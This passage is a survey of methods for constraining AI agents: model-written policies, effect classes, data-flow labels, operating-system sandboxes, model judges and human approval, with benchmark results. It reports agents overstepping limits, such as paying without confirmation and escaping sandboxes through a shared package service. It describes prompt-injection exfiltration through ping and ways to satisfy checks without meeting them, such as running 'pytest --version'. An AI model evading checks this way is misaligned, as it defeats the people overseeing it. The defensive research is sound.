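Most of the attacks that Sapien's policies allowed depended on the meaning of some text (82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon). In most of these cases, the policy let the agent write a file or message, but no fixed test could determine whether the contents were right. Others involved requests to follow instructions that an attacker might have written.

On AgentDojo, another 16.1% used tools that only read information. Sapien often leaves such tools unrestricted so the agent can explore, and one attack only required the agent to visit a web address the attacker chose.

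The remaining attacks, 1.8% on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon, succeeded because the model wrote looser policies than it could have written in the policy language. Some policies limited the agent to the right folder but not to a specific file, so it could alter other files there. In one policy, the model misspelt an argument's name, which left the real argument unrestricted.

### Completed tasks and waiting time

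On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy, depending on the model. Agents with the tool list completed zero to two fewer. On the Toolathlon sample, agents with Sapien completed 43 of 80 runs, and agents without a policy completed 45. On the full Toolathlon set, the success rate with Sapien was within 4% of the rate without a policy.

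Sapien did better than the tool list on Toolathlon. The writer of a tool list has to allow or block a sensitive tool for the whole task, and often blocks it. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to carry out a list of jobs from an email. The tool list blocked all outgoing email because the user had not asked for any, so the task failed when one of the jobs required a reply. After the agent had read the email, Sapien allowed it to reply, but only to the sender.

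When Sapien made a task fail, the policy writer had often guessed wrong about data it could not read. One test looked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another task, the user wanted to change a standing order for rent, but the bank's records listed it as a single payment, so the model answering the yes-or-no question rejected the change.

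On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of those refusals blocked the one change the task required, so the agent had no other way to finish.

Writing the policy also takes time. Toolathlon tasks averaged 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. The delay is more noticeable on AgentDojo because its tasks are short. They averaged 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 seconds without a policy.

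### Is a model-written policy any more reliable than the model?

Hong and colleagues, who studied which requirements a program can enforce, object to writing a new policy for each task. They argue that having a model write the rules "reintroduces the reliability concerns" that the rules were meant to remove. Having users write a precise policy for every request would avoid this problem, but Hong and colleagues consider that impractical in most settings.

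Tiffany and colleagues accept that their method may seem circular, but reply that the policy writer has an easier and safer job than the agent. It reads no text from outsiders, except from sources whose instructions the user has chosen to follow, so an attacker cannot influence it. It also translates one request into one policy, whereas an agent works through dozens of steps and can drift further from the request at each one.

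The reply is convincing about attackers, because a planted instruction cannot alter a policy whose writer never reads it, however easily the model is misled. Progent has only part of this protection. Its policy writer reads tool results, so the system relies on someone to refuse bad expansions of the policy.

Among the reported failures, the hotel name, the loosely restricted folders and the misspelt argument were mistakes by a policy writer that no attacker had influenced. Such mistakes were not frequent enough to cancel the benefit, but they are the unreliability that Hong and colleagues predicted. Tiffany and colleagues note that a check against the tools' documentation would have caught the misspelt argument. *NOMOS* applies checks of this kind to its fixed rules, and a system could also run them on a policy written for a single task.

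Other failures do not support the objection. In the banking re-run, the requests did not contain the recipient's account, so even a careful human author with the same information could not have named it. Sapien's stored results would help with the refunds but less with the bill, because an attacker who can add text to the file can add a second account number, and a test that accepts any account in the file would accept both. A human author also could not have written a fixed test for whether a summary of job interviews is honest.

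An important advantage of a fixed policy is that people can review it once, test it on old sessions and correct a mistake for every later task. A task-specific policy is written for one request, and the agent usually starts work before anyone has read it. Developers can measure how often the policy writer makes mistakes on a large set of requests, as these studies did, but this doesn't guarantee that the next policy will be correct, so it isn't enough for a company that has to rule out certain actions altogether.

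Hong and colleagues recommend fixed rules for domain-specific agents, while Tiffany and colleagues focus on general-purpose ones. But when a request is vague, a task-specific policy has the same problem as a fixed one. A policy for "handle my inbox", for example, has to allow almost everything the email tools can do.

Fixed and generated policies can also work together. Progent applies the organisation's fixed rules first, and a generated policy cannot permit a call that those rules forbid. If a bank forbade all payments above $500, the limit would hold even if the model wrote a careless policy for a refund. The bank would have to write the limit as a rule that forbids larger payments, not one that allows payments up to $500. Progent consults the generated policy only when no fixed rule applies, so the second rule would let the agent make any small payment to anyone, even while summarising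 an inbox.

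## Restricting effects and data flows instead of listing acceptable plans

A bank can forbid its agent to make payments above $500 without knowing what the user will ask for, because the limit applies to every task. Several research groups have built systems that enforce a few rules of this kind, such as "no irreversible action without the user's confirmation", instead of deciding whether a whole plan is acceptable.

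These rules are much shorter than a full specification, but the validator accepts any bad plan that doesn't break them. Somebody still has to supply the facts the rules refer to.

### Four effects for every tool

A rule can refer to a kind of tool instead of naming each one. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop for training and testing agents. Each tool in EffectWorld has one of four declared effects, and each effect has a rule.

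| Effect | What the tool does | Example from the shop | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Works out a result from its arguments alone | Estimate a delivery date | Don't call it for a value you already have |
| Read | Looks at stored data | Look up an order | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that a later call can correct | Add an item to the cart | Read the current data first |
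| Destructive | Does something nobody can take back | Pay for an order | Get the user's confirmation first |

An action's class depends on its consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients may already have read it.

Each tool's declaration also covers whether calling the tool twice has the same result as calling it once, and which records it reads and writes. For example, cancelling an order twice does no extra harm, but paying twice does. A program can then check three safety rules by replaying an agent's calls. The user must have confirmed every destructive call, the agent must not have repeated a call that should happen only once, and the agent must have read each record before changing it. These rules don't refer to specific tools, so adding a tool requires a declaration but no new rule.

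Kovalenko and Redchych used the declarations to train and score small models, not to block their calls. They trained Qwen3-4B on the office tools and tested it on 17 shop tools that were not used in training. Its success rate on 547 shop tasks rose from 74% to 83%, but the number of payments, cancellations and refunds it made without confirmation also rose, from 7 to 24. In another version, the researchers wrote each tool's effect into its description and renamed some of the training tools. That version made 19 unconfirmed calls, and the drop from 24 could be due to chance.

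The purchases are a good argument for having a program enforce the rules. The trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying something. In one example, the simulated user objected to the wording of the answer and the model paid again. A validator with the same declarations would have refused the first payment because nobody had confirmed it, even though the model had not learned to ask before using shop tools.

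### When a declaration is wrong or too broad

If a developer marks the refund tool as "write" instead of "destructive", the validator lets the agent pay refunds without asking. Replaying the log would not reveal the mistake, because the replay relies on the same declaration. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote all their tools and declarations themselves, so their results do not show how often other people would mislabel a tool.

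The Model Context Protocol lets publishers mark a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. But under its specification these marks are only hints, and developers should not base security decisions on them. An organisation that wants to enforce rules about effects therefore has to check each mark or decide which publishers to trust.

No single class fits a shell, because one command lists a folder and another deletes it. If the shell is classed as "destructive", the user has to confirm every command, including the harmless ones. If it is classed as "read", the validator lets every command through. Narrower tools have a milder form of this problem. Refunds of one dollar and ten thousand dollars belong to the same class, so a rule that treats them differently has to include the amount.

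A confirmation also shows only that the user agreed to something. EffectWorld's simulated user agrees to any proposal it recognises, even one about the wrong record, and the checker counts this as a confirmation. In 29 of the office tasks, two calendar events had the same title and could be distinguished only by date. One of the trained models deleted the wrong event in 12 of those tasks.

### Labels that travel with the data

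Effect classes also don't capture where a call's arguments came from. An email falls in the same class whether its address came from the user or from planted text. Information-flow control, a technique from computer security, attaches a label to each piece of data and copies that label to anything derived from the data. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues used it to build an agent called FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

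FIDES records whether data is trusted and who may read it. If the agent derives z from x and y, the label of z is the join of the other two labels, written with the symbol ⊔:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. When data combines several sources, only people allowed to read every source may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cho may read one report, and Ben, Cho and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cho may read a summary of both.

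Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two rules that use these labels:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may call the tool only if it made the decision from trusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Calls to tools with serious consequences must satisfy the first rule. Calls to tools that send data out must satisfy either rule, so a user can still deliberately send a document to someone who is not on the document's list. All other calls are allowed.

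The first rule would block most useful work if the model that plans the calls also read every email and web page. FIDES and CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, therefore use a second model, following a design that Willison proposed in 2023. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague on Slack:

1. The planning model calls the email tool. The software stores the untrusted emails in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
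2. The planning model asks the second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The software stores the summary in another untrusted variable.
3. The planning model sends the second variable to the colleague named in the request.

Text planted in an email can distort the summary, but it cannot change the recipient or add another message, because the planning model never reads that text. Sapien also passes on results that its policy writer has not read, but it has a model write new rules for each request, while FIDES applies the same two rules to every task.

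CaMeL runs the model's plan through an interpreter that enforces the policies. Kolluri and colleagues note that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. CaMeL therefore cannot handle a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app". FIDES can open a variable and read the to-do list, but its context then becomes untrusted, so the first rule blocks any serious action.

FIDES can also query the second model and restrict its answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may let such an answer influence an action, because planted text can then change only one bit. But a wrong answer can still do a lot of damage if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

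*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the design in another way. It lets a second model call tools, but the labels restrict which calls that model can make once it has read untrusted data.

Neither rule covers mistakes made from trusted data. If the user asks the agent to cancel one flight and it cancels another, every input was trusted and the call satisfies the first rule. The labels also track only direct copies and derivations, so someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may still learn something about the secret data behind those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter property would, in effect, forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

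### The cost in completed tasks and approvals

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same policy checks, by 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with o1, both now old models. However, Kolluri and colleagues report that rules of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% compared with unprotected agents.

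They consider that comparison unfair because a company would not normally let an unprotected agent complete its tasks without asking anyone. A person would have to approve its serious actions. They propose counting how many approvals an agent needs, assuming it has to ask only when a call breaks a rule.

Their own agent, Prudentia, adds information about the rules and labels to FIDES so that the model can plan around them. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, another benchmark, but none of the WASP tasks requires the agent to choose its steps based on what it reads.

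Some of the reduction in approval requests comes from asking the user about data instead of individual calls. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a serious action. If the user endorses the email, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent can carry out all ten. Otherwise, the user has to approve ten separate calls. Endorsing the email is quicker, but if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user doesn't notice, the endorsement covers that item too.

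### Why labels spread

Unless the system allows exceptions, labels can only become more restrictive as an agent reads more data. Suppose an assistant reads a calendar that Ana, Ben and Cho may see, a contract open to Ana and Ben, a salary file open only to Ana, and then a web page. The web page makes its context untrusted, and the salary file means that only Ana may read anything it writes. The assistant therefore cannot invite Ben to lunch, even if the invitation uses nothing from the salary file.

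In an ordinary program, analysis can often determine which variables affected a result. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, so Christodorescu and colleagues note that the software has to assume every input affected the output. If the agent keeps working in the same context, every piece of data eventually carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

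One remedy is to divide the work among several agents, so that reading the salary file restricts only one of them. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) simulated this without language models. Most of the tests used 1,000 artificial tasks of 20 tool calls each. Some calls introduced a "sensitive" label, which spread to any agent that received the data. The study measured the share of calls that introduced the label or were made by an agent that already had it.

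More agents and more direct links between them reduced the spread, because fewer messages passed through agents that did not need them. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, sending messages through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread. But somebody has to monitor every link, and the number of links rises from 10 for five fully connected agents to 190 for twenty.

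No arrangement removed the problem. The measure overstates the practical loss because a real policy would allow many of the affected calls. Even so, Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a way to remove labels.

### Exceptions bring the specification back

Security researchers use the term "declassification" for a permitted release of confidential data. *Agent libOS* (2026) summarises older work that classifies release rules by what data may be released, who may release it, and where and when they may do so.

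Suppose a company wants its agent to send the monthly payroll total to an outside accountant who is not allowed to read the salary file. The rule might allow the agent to send only the total, through the payroll tool, after the month has ended and with the finance manager's authorisation. Enforcing "only the total" then requires a predicate that distinguishes a total from a single salary. Writing these conditions is the same kind of work as writing a full specification, and every further exception requires more of it.

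Adding new labels takes similar work. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a data-flow system for groups of agents, with seven default labels. Anyone adding another must first specify the patterns that count as evidence for it, its permitted values, the tools it concerns, how far it spreads, and when to block or release the data.

Software can reduce the number of exceptions by estimating which inputs mattered. *GIF* (2026) describes a method that measures how strongly each part of the input influenced the output. But an influential input can be harmless, and the user's request may require private information, so the system has a language model make the final decision. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a model also decides whether to release data to unknown recipients, answering "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

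Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because the right decision depends heavily on the situation. Instead, they have a person approve individual calls. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that digital signatures could justify some exceptions for untrusted data, such as technical documentation signed by its publisher, although a signature proves only who wrote the text and not that following it is safe.

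### Limits in the operating system

FIDES tracks only data that passes through the agent's own tool calls. If the agent starts a script, the script can open files and connections that have no labels. The operating system handles every file and connection the script opens, so it can limit them. A sandbox is a set of such limits on the files, programs and network addresses a process can use.

A sandbox can fail if it allows access to a service that has wider access than the sandbox does. In the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes that blocked direct connections to the internet. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the agents could all reach a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents reached the internet by having this service make requests for them, and they communicated by storing data there for other agents to read.

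An ordinary sandbox also cannot express a rule such as "run the tests before committing". *ActPlane* adds rules about order and data flow to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For a project written in Python, the rule might look like this:

```
kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
```

The kernel stops the commit unless the test program `pytest` has finished successfully since the last change to a Python file. The rule applies even if a script makes the commit. But it checks only that `pytest` ran and reported success, so an agent could satisfy it by running `pytest --version`, which prints a version number without running any tests. The agent could also make the commit with a different program, since the rule matches only `git`.

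The same system can label a process that reads a password file and then block its network connections. These labels spread too, and the suggested way to clear accumulated labels is to start a fresh process.

### What 64 projects ask of their coding agents

*ActPlane* began with a study of the rules that developers write for coding agents. The instruction files from 64 popular software projects contained 2,116 separate statements, of which 1,361 were rules. A language model classified them, and people checked a sample of 100.

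About 17% of the rules concern matters such as tone or reasoning, which the operating system cannot check. The other 1,127 concern files, commands or connections. The researchers asked what someone would need to know to turn each of these into a precise check.

| What the rule requires | Share of 1,127 rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own text | 26.4% | "Never push to main directly." |
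| Knowledge of the project | 64.2% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |
| Knowledge of the current task | 9.4% | "Do not update dependencies without approval." |

A vendor could therefore write only about a quarter of these checks in advance for every customer. Of the rules about the order of events or the flow of data, 95% require knowledge of the project or task. *ActPlane* can enforce 607 of the 1,361 rules (45%). Enforcing most of the others would require inspecting file contents, which other software does better.

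The projects are popular open-source ones, mostly concerned with AI agents, so a bank's rules might look different. But the survey is useful evidence that a few properties applied to every project are not enough, because most of the rules these developers wanted were specific to their own project.

### Rules that the agent writes for itself

*ActPlane* has an AI agent write the missing rules, since it already reads the project's files. The kernel separates rules loaded before the agent starts, which the agent cannot weaken, from rules the agent adds later. The later rules only help the agent avoid mistakes, because an attacker who controlled the agent could leave them out.

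GPT-5.5 translated all 607 rules into code that the system accepted, at about 3 cents per rule, compared with the researchers' estimate of about $11 for an engineer. Code that runs may still be wrong. In a separate test with 38 of the rules, translated by Claude Opus 4.6, the system detected 77.2% of the violations but also wrongly stepped in in 18 of the 76 cases in which the agent had complied. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of these 18 errors. After the researchers showed the model which violations it had missed and let it revise its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%, though they measured this on the same cases.

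When the kernel stopped an action and identified the rule the agent had broken, the agent went on to comply 97.7% of the time, compared with 31.4% when it received only a generic error message.

In another experiment, a model read the descriptions of 361 tasks that asked an agent to do something unsafe, such as copying out passwords. It wrote rules for 303 of them but not for the other 58, whose descriptions named nothing specific for the operating system to check. Without any rules, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of the 361 tasks. The rules prevented this in 78 of the 106 (74%), but they also interfered in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without them. The harms that got through included harmful messages to people, harmful file contents, and changes inside a service such as a database, where the operating system's kernel could not observe the effect.

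These policies were task-specific, so the model has to repeat this work for every request. On 21 coding tasks, the agent responsible for the rules changed them 110 times, or about five times per task. The checks themselves slowed an agent's tool use by only 1.9%.

### Several narrow tools in place of a broad one

A developer can also replace a broad tool with a narrower one. Claude Code, for example, used to let its agent run the command `ping` without the user's approval, though many other commands that could send data out required it. `ping` tests whether another computer is reachable, and it first looks up that computer's name. In an attack that Christodorescu and colleagues analyse, instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them into the name. The lookup then sent the keys to the attacker's server. If the tool had tested only servers from a fixed list,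 the agent could not have put the keys into the name.

Narrow tools also make the other methods easier to apply. No single effect class fits a shell, but "list a folder" and "delete a folder" each have one. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, a medical assistant broke fewer rules with eight specific tools than with two general ones, even without checks.

Without a shell, the agent can no longer do things that nobody planned for, such as combining existing programs to convert an unusual file format or repair a broken installation. Somebody has to write, describe and test a new tool for each of these jobs before the agent can do it.

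EffectWorld lets a model send several tool calls together, and a later call can use a field from an earlier result. The combined calls can't do any other computation, so a program can work out in advance which calls depend on which. On the office tasks, Kovalenko and Redchych found that one model was as successful with combined calls as with one call at a time, and needed 41% fewer turns. But an agent that has to add up ten invoices needs another tool for the addition, or the model has to do the arithmetic itself.

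Removing the shell from a coding agent may restrict it less than it seems to. Suppose the agent can only read files, write files and run the tests. It can still write a test that deletes a folder and then run that test. Because the test tool can run any program the agent writes, the developer still needs limits in the operating system.

### What somebody has to write, and how often

| Method | What somebody has to write | When they have to write more | Harms that remain possible |
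|---|---|---|---|
| Effect classes | A few rules, and a declaration for each tool | When a tool arrives or its behaviour changes | The wrong action of a permitted kind; anything a wrong declaration hides |
| Data-flow labels | Two general rules, labels for each data source, a category for each tool, and exceptions | When a source or tool arrives, and whenever legitimate work needs a new exception | Mistakes made from trusted data; false or misleading text; effects outside the agent's tool calls |
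| Operating-system limits | Rules about files, programs and connections | For each project, and sometimes for each task | Harmful text; actions inside an outside service; another program with the same effect |
| Narrow tools | The tools themselves, with their argument types and checks | Whenever users need something the tools cannot do | Misuse of a permitted tool; anything a tool can do that its name does not suggest |

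Effect classes require the least writing, because twenty tools need only twenty short declarations and the rules stay the same. Data-flow labels protect better against planted instructions, but the work of maintaining them depends on the number of exceptions. The developers' survey suggests that operating-system limits need the most work per project, unless an organisation is satisfied with a basic sandbox.

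The methods cover different harms, so an organisation can combine them. Labels can stop planted text from determining who receives a payment, while a sandbox limits what a script can reach. Some errors would still pass every check. Suppose a customer with two reservations asks the airline agent to cancel the one for Friday. The agent reads both from the airline's records, picks the wrong one, and asks "Cancel reservation 4821?" The customer does not remember which number is which and says yes. The data is trusted, the customer has confirmed the call, and the agent has used a narrow tool as intended.

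## Leaving the remaining cases to model judges and people

No set of fixed rules covers every call a general-purpose agent might make. A common way to handle the rest is to use three checks, starting with the one that takes the least effort. Fixed rules accept or refuse the clear cases, a language model judges the calls that no rule covers, and a person confirms those where a mistake would do serious damage.

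### One email through three layers

Suppose a user tells an office assistant, "Send the signed contract to our new auditor. Her address is in the handover notes." The agent opens the notes, finds an email address outside the company and proposes emailing the contract there.

The company has two fixed rules on email. One allows any message to a colleague, and the other blocks any file labelled "confidential" from being sent outside the company. The contract has no label and the auditor is not a colleague, so neither rule applies. A stricter rule could block emails to anyone the user had not named, as the *NOMOS* rules did, but it would also block this legitimate request.

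The program therefore passes the call to the model judge, whose verdict depends on what the developer lets it read. If the judge receives only the user's messages and the proposed call, it can confirm that the user wanted an auditor to have the contract, but not that the address came from the notes. If it also receives the notes, it can find the address there, but it still cannot determine whether the address is right.

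Because nobody can take back an email, the company also requires the user to confirm before the agent sends an attachment to a new outside address. A prompt that shows the address, the file name and the document the address came from gives the user details to check, which "Allow send_email?" alone would not. The user may then notice that the auditor's firm uses a different domain, a fact the company's files might not contain.

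### A judge that reads the conversation

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a judge for customer-service agents. Before the agent is deployed, a language model turns the written policy into a checklist for each tool that changes data. When the agent proposes a call to one of these tools, the judge receives the policy, the checklist and the conversation, including tool results. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also sends the agent a short message about what is missing, such as an offer of travel insurance before a booking.

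Kang and colleagues justify the judge by counting requirements in the airline policy. They find that a program cannot check 29 of the 43 from a call's arguments alone. But according to their labels, ten of those 29 need only a lookup in the airline's records, which a fixed rule can do. The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation.

They tested the judge on the 50 airline tasks from *τ²-Bench*, running each task four times. The same model served as agent and judge. The agent should refuse the customer's request in 24 of the tasks and change the database in the other 26. A task counts as a success in the table only if all four runs succeeded.

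| Model | All tasks, without and with the judge | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Tasks that require a change (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% → 58% | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

Almost all the gain came from refusals, where the judge had a perfect score with every model. On the retail and telecoms tasks, which the researchers ran only with GPT 5.4, the success rate rose by about one percentage point.

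Kang and colleagues also report verdicts on single calls. In the refusal tasks, the judge blocked 14 of 14 calls with GPT 5.4, 3 of 4 with Sonnet and 18 of 19 with Gemini. In the tasks that require a change, it blocked between 36% and 55% of calls. The researchers labelled each call by its task, not on its own merits, so these figures are not error rates. For example, a block is correct if the agent skipped a required step on the way to a legitimate change.

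In individual cases, the judges wrongly allowed some actions and wrongly blocked others. In one, the judge accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and only the booking system's check stopped the payment. In another, the Gemini judge blocked a change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of "yes". The agent completed that task in all four runs without the judge but in only one run with it. A fixed rule that looks for an exact word makes the same mistake, and avoiding it is one of the main reasons to use a model.

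The conversation is essential to this kind of judge. When the researchers gave the judge only the record of tool calls and results, none of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded. A separate judge also worked better than asking the agent to review its own call, which raised GPT 5.4's success rate from 46% to 50%.

### The running cost of a judge

In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, a typical check took 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4 and 19.2 seconds with Gemini. Average task time rose from 32 to 45 seconds with GPT 5.4 and from 68 to 112 seconds with Gemini. The checks cost only roughly one cent per task. Using the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the judge cut the typical check to 2.6 seconds and removed almost all of the delay, but the success rate fell from 58% to 52%.

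*NOMOS* compares its compiled rules with its own version of this judge on the airline tasks. The average run took 37.1 seconds with the judge and 21.3 seconds with the rules. The judge made 347 model calls over 250 runs, one for each proposed change to the database, while the rules made none and took about three microseconds per decision. Task success was almost the same, at 47.2% with the judge and 47.6% with the rules. When the judge was a locally run model, only 16% of tasks succeeded in all five runs, compared with 32% for the rules.

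These delays are tolerable for an airline agent, which proposes one or two changes per conversation. But a coding agent can run a hundred commands in a session, and checking them all at eight seconds each would add more than 13 minutes.

### One policy in three forms

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares a model judge with fixed rules more directly, using one policy written in three forms: logic rules for a solver, ordinary program code with risk scores and conditions, and instructions for the open model gpt-oss-120b. All three versions received the same structured facts about each tool and task, such as whether the tool can reach the network and whether the task permits that.

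The main test had 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with a sequence of calls. In one sequence, the agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, an outside service for storing code. Each call is acceptable alone, but together they could send the records outside the company.

All three versions gave the expected verdict in all 20 scenarios. Ravindran and Deochake caution that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the result shows that the versions match the intended policy, not how accurate they would be on unfamiliar cases. The rules also covered every scenario, so the test provides little evidence of how a judge would perform in a layered system, where it receives only the calls that the rules leave open.

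The model also needed the explicit rules. When the researchers removed them from its instructions but kept the facts, it judged 15 of the 20 scenarios correctly. The published scores imply that 14 of the 20 should have been refused, so a program that refused everything would have done almost as well. Without the rules, the model wrongly refused four of the six acceptable scenarios and wrongly allowed one of the others. The program code also became less accurate without its rules on sequences, missing four of the eight.

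A second test asked whether to admit each of 16 tools, half of which were malicious copies of real ones. Given the tools' descriptions, a record of their system calls and the effects observed in trial runs, each version rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. An analysis of the source code exposed more of the malicious tools, but it also revealed powerful functions in the harmless ones:

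| Version | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic rules | 7 | 2 |
| Model | 7 | 2 |
| Program code | 8 | 5 |

The model used about 2,750 input tokens (pieces of text) and 590 output tokens for each runtime verdict, or 3.3 million tokens for a thousand verdicts. Ravindran and Deochake found the solver's running time negligible. The logic rules mainly required people's time to choose the vocabulary, write the rules and define exceptions for legitimate behaviour.

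### Approval as a policy type

A developer can also write the requirement for human approval as a rule. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes this in CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM, where Tool Approval is one of five policy types. After the agent writes code for its next step, a program scans the code for tools that the developer has marked as sensitive. If it finds one, it pauses the agent until someone approves. The check runs outside the model's reasoning, so it does not depend on the model to request approval. A developer can also configure automatic approval, in which case nobody reviews the call.

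Shlomov and colleagues report that adding five policies to CUGA raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on 26 business tasks from 46% to 78%. They attribute the gain to policies that decline unsupported requests, warn about unreliable tools and prescribe the steps of a procedure, so the experiment is not evidence about how well people decide when CUGA asks them.

An approval policy for a whole tool can also produce many approval prompts. If a company marks its email tool as sensitive, the user has to approve every reply to a colleague as well as the contract for the auditor.

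### What people do with frequent prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. The likely result is what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

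A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they read some requests more carefully than others. They also started a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips approval prompts entirely.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in a study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command, which never ran.

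The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's model judge blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

A second check by these testers would have added little, since they stopped only six of the 116 commands the judge let through. People might do better if they saw a prompt only once a day, though even the testers who had seen few prompts missed most of the dangerous commands.

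Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. The study is still good evidence that a person's click does not prove they reviewed the command.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic describes its layers as follows:

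1. Fixed rules allow tools that only read, together with specific commands the user has approved in advance.
2. The program also allows changes to files inside the project, which the user can review later.
3. A model judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only if the quick answer is to block.
4. When the judge blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user.

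Auto mode also suspends some of the user's own rules. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, would let the agent run almost anything before the judge could review it.

Anthropic measured the judge's errors at launch on three sets of tool calls.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick answer alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
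| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removed most false refusals but nearly tripled the rate of false acceptances on the real cases. There were only 52 real cases, so the true rate of false acceptances could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the false acceptances that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

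Anthropic's judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the results to keep planted instructions away from the judge, and the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Without the results, the judge cannot tell whether the agent found a target in a document or invented it, which a careful reviewer would want to know in the case of the auditor's email. PolicyGuard's judge receives the tool results and can check where a value came from, but it also reads anything an outsider has written in them.

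Later tests give mixed results. Anthropic reports that an outside group, Apollo Research, tested the judge with artificial attacks, and that the resulting changes cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. In another outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the judge can explain little of that result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Ambiguous requests are the ones that most need a judge, so a low miss rate on obvious dangers or a single average isn't enough to show that the judge is reliable.

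### Does a fallible judge destroy the guarantee?

The main objection to model judges is that they may give the wrong verdict on any call, so a company can no longer promise that a forbidden action will never happen. Kang and colleagues accept that their judge "raises but does not guarantee policy adherence". They also point out that a compiled rule can misrepresent the written policy, however reliably a program applies it. But a developer can test and correct a fixed rule once, whereas a judge that decides one case correctly may still fail on the next if it is worded differently.

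A stronger reply is that a judge does no damage to the guarantee if it can only narrow what the fixed rules permit. Let A be the set of calls that the rules allow, and J the set that the judge accepts. If a call needs both, the agent can carry out only

A ∩ J ⊆ A

Every call that runs is one the fixed rules allow, no matter how often the judge is wrong. For rules about the order of calls, the program has to check a log of the calls that ran, not the calls the agent proposed. Otherwise it could count a lookup as completed when the judge had blocked it.

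In the layered arrangement, however, the judge also decides the calls that no rule covers. If U is the set of these undecided calls, the agent can carry out

A ∪ (U ∩ J)

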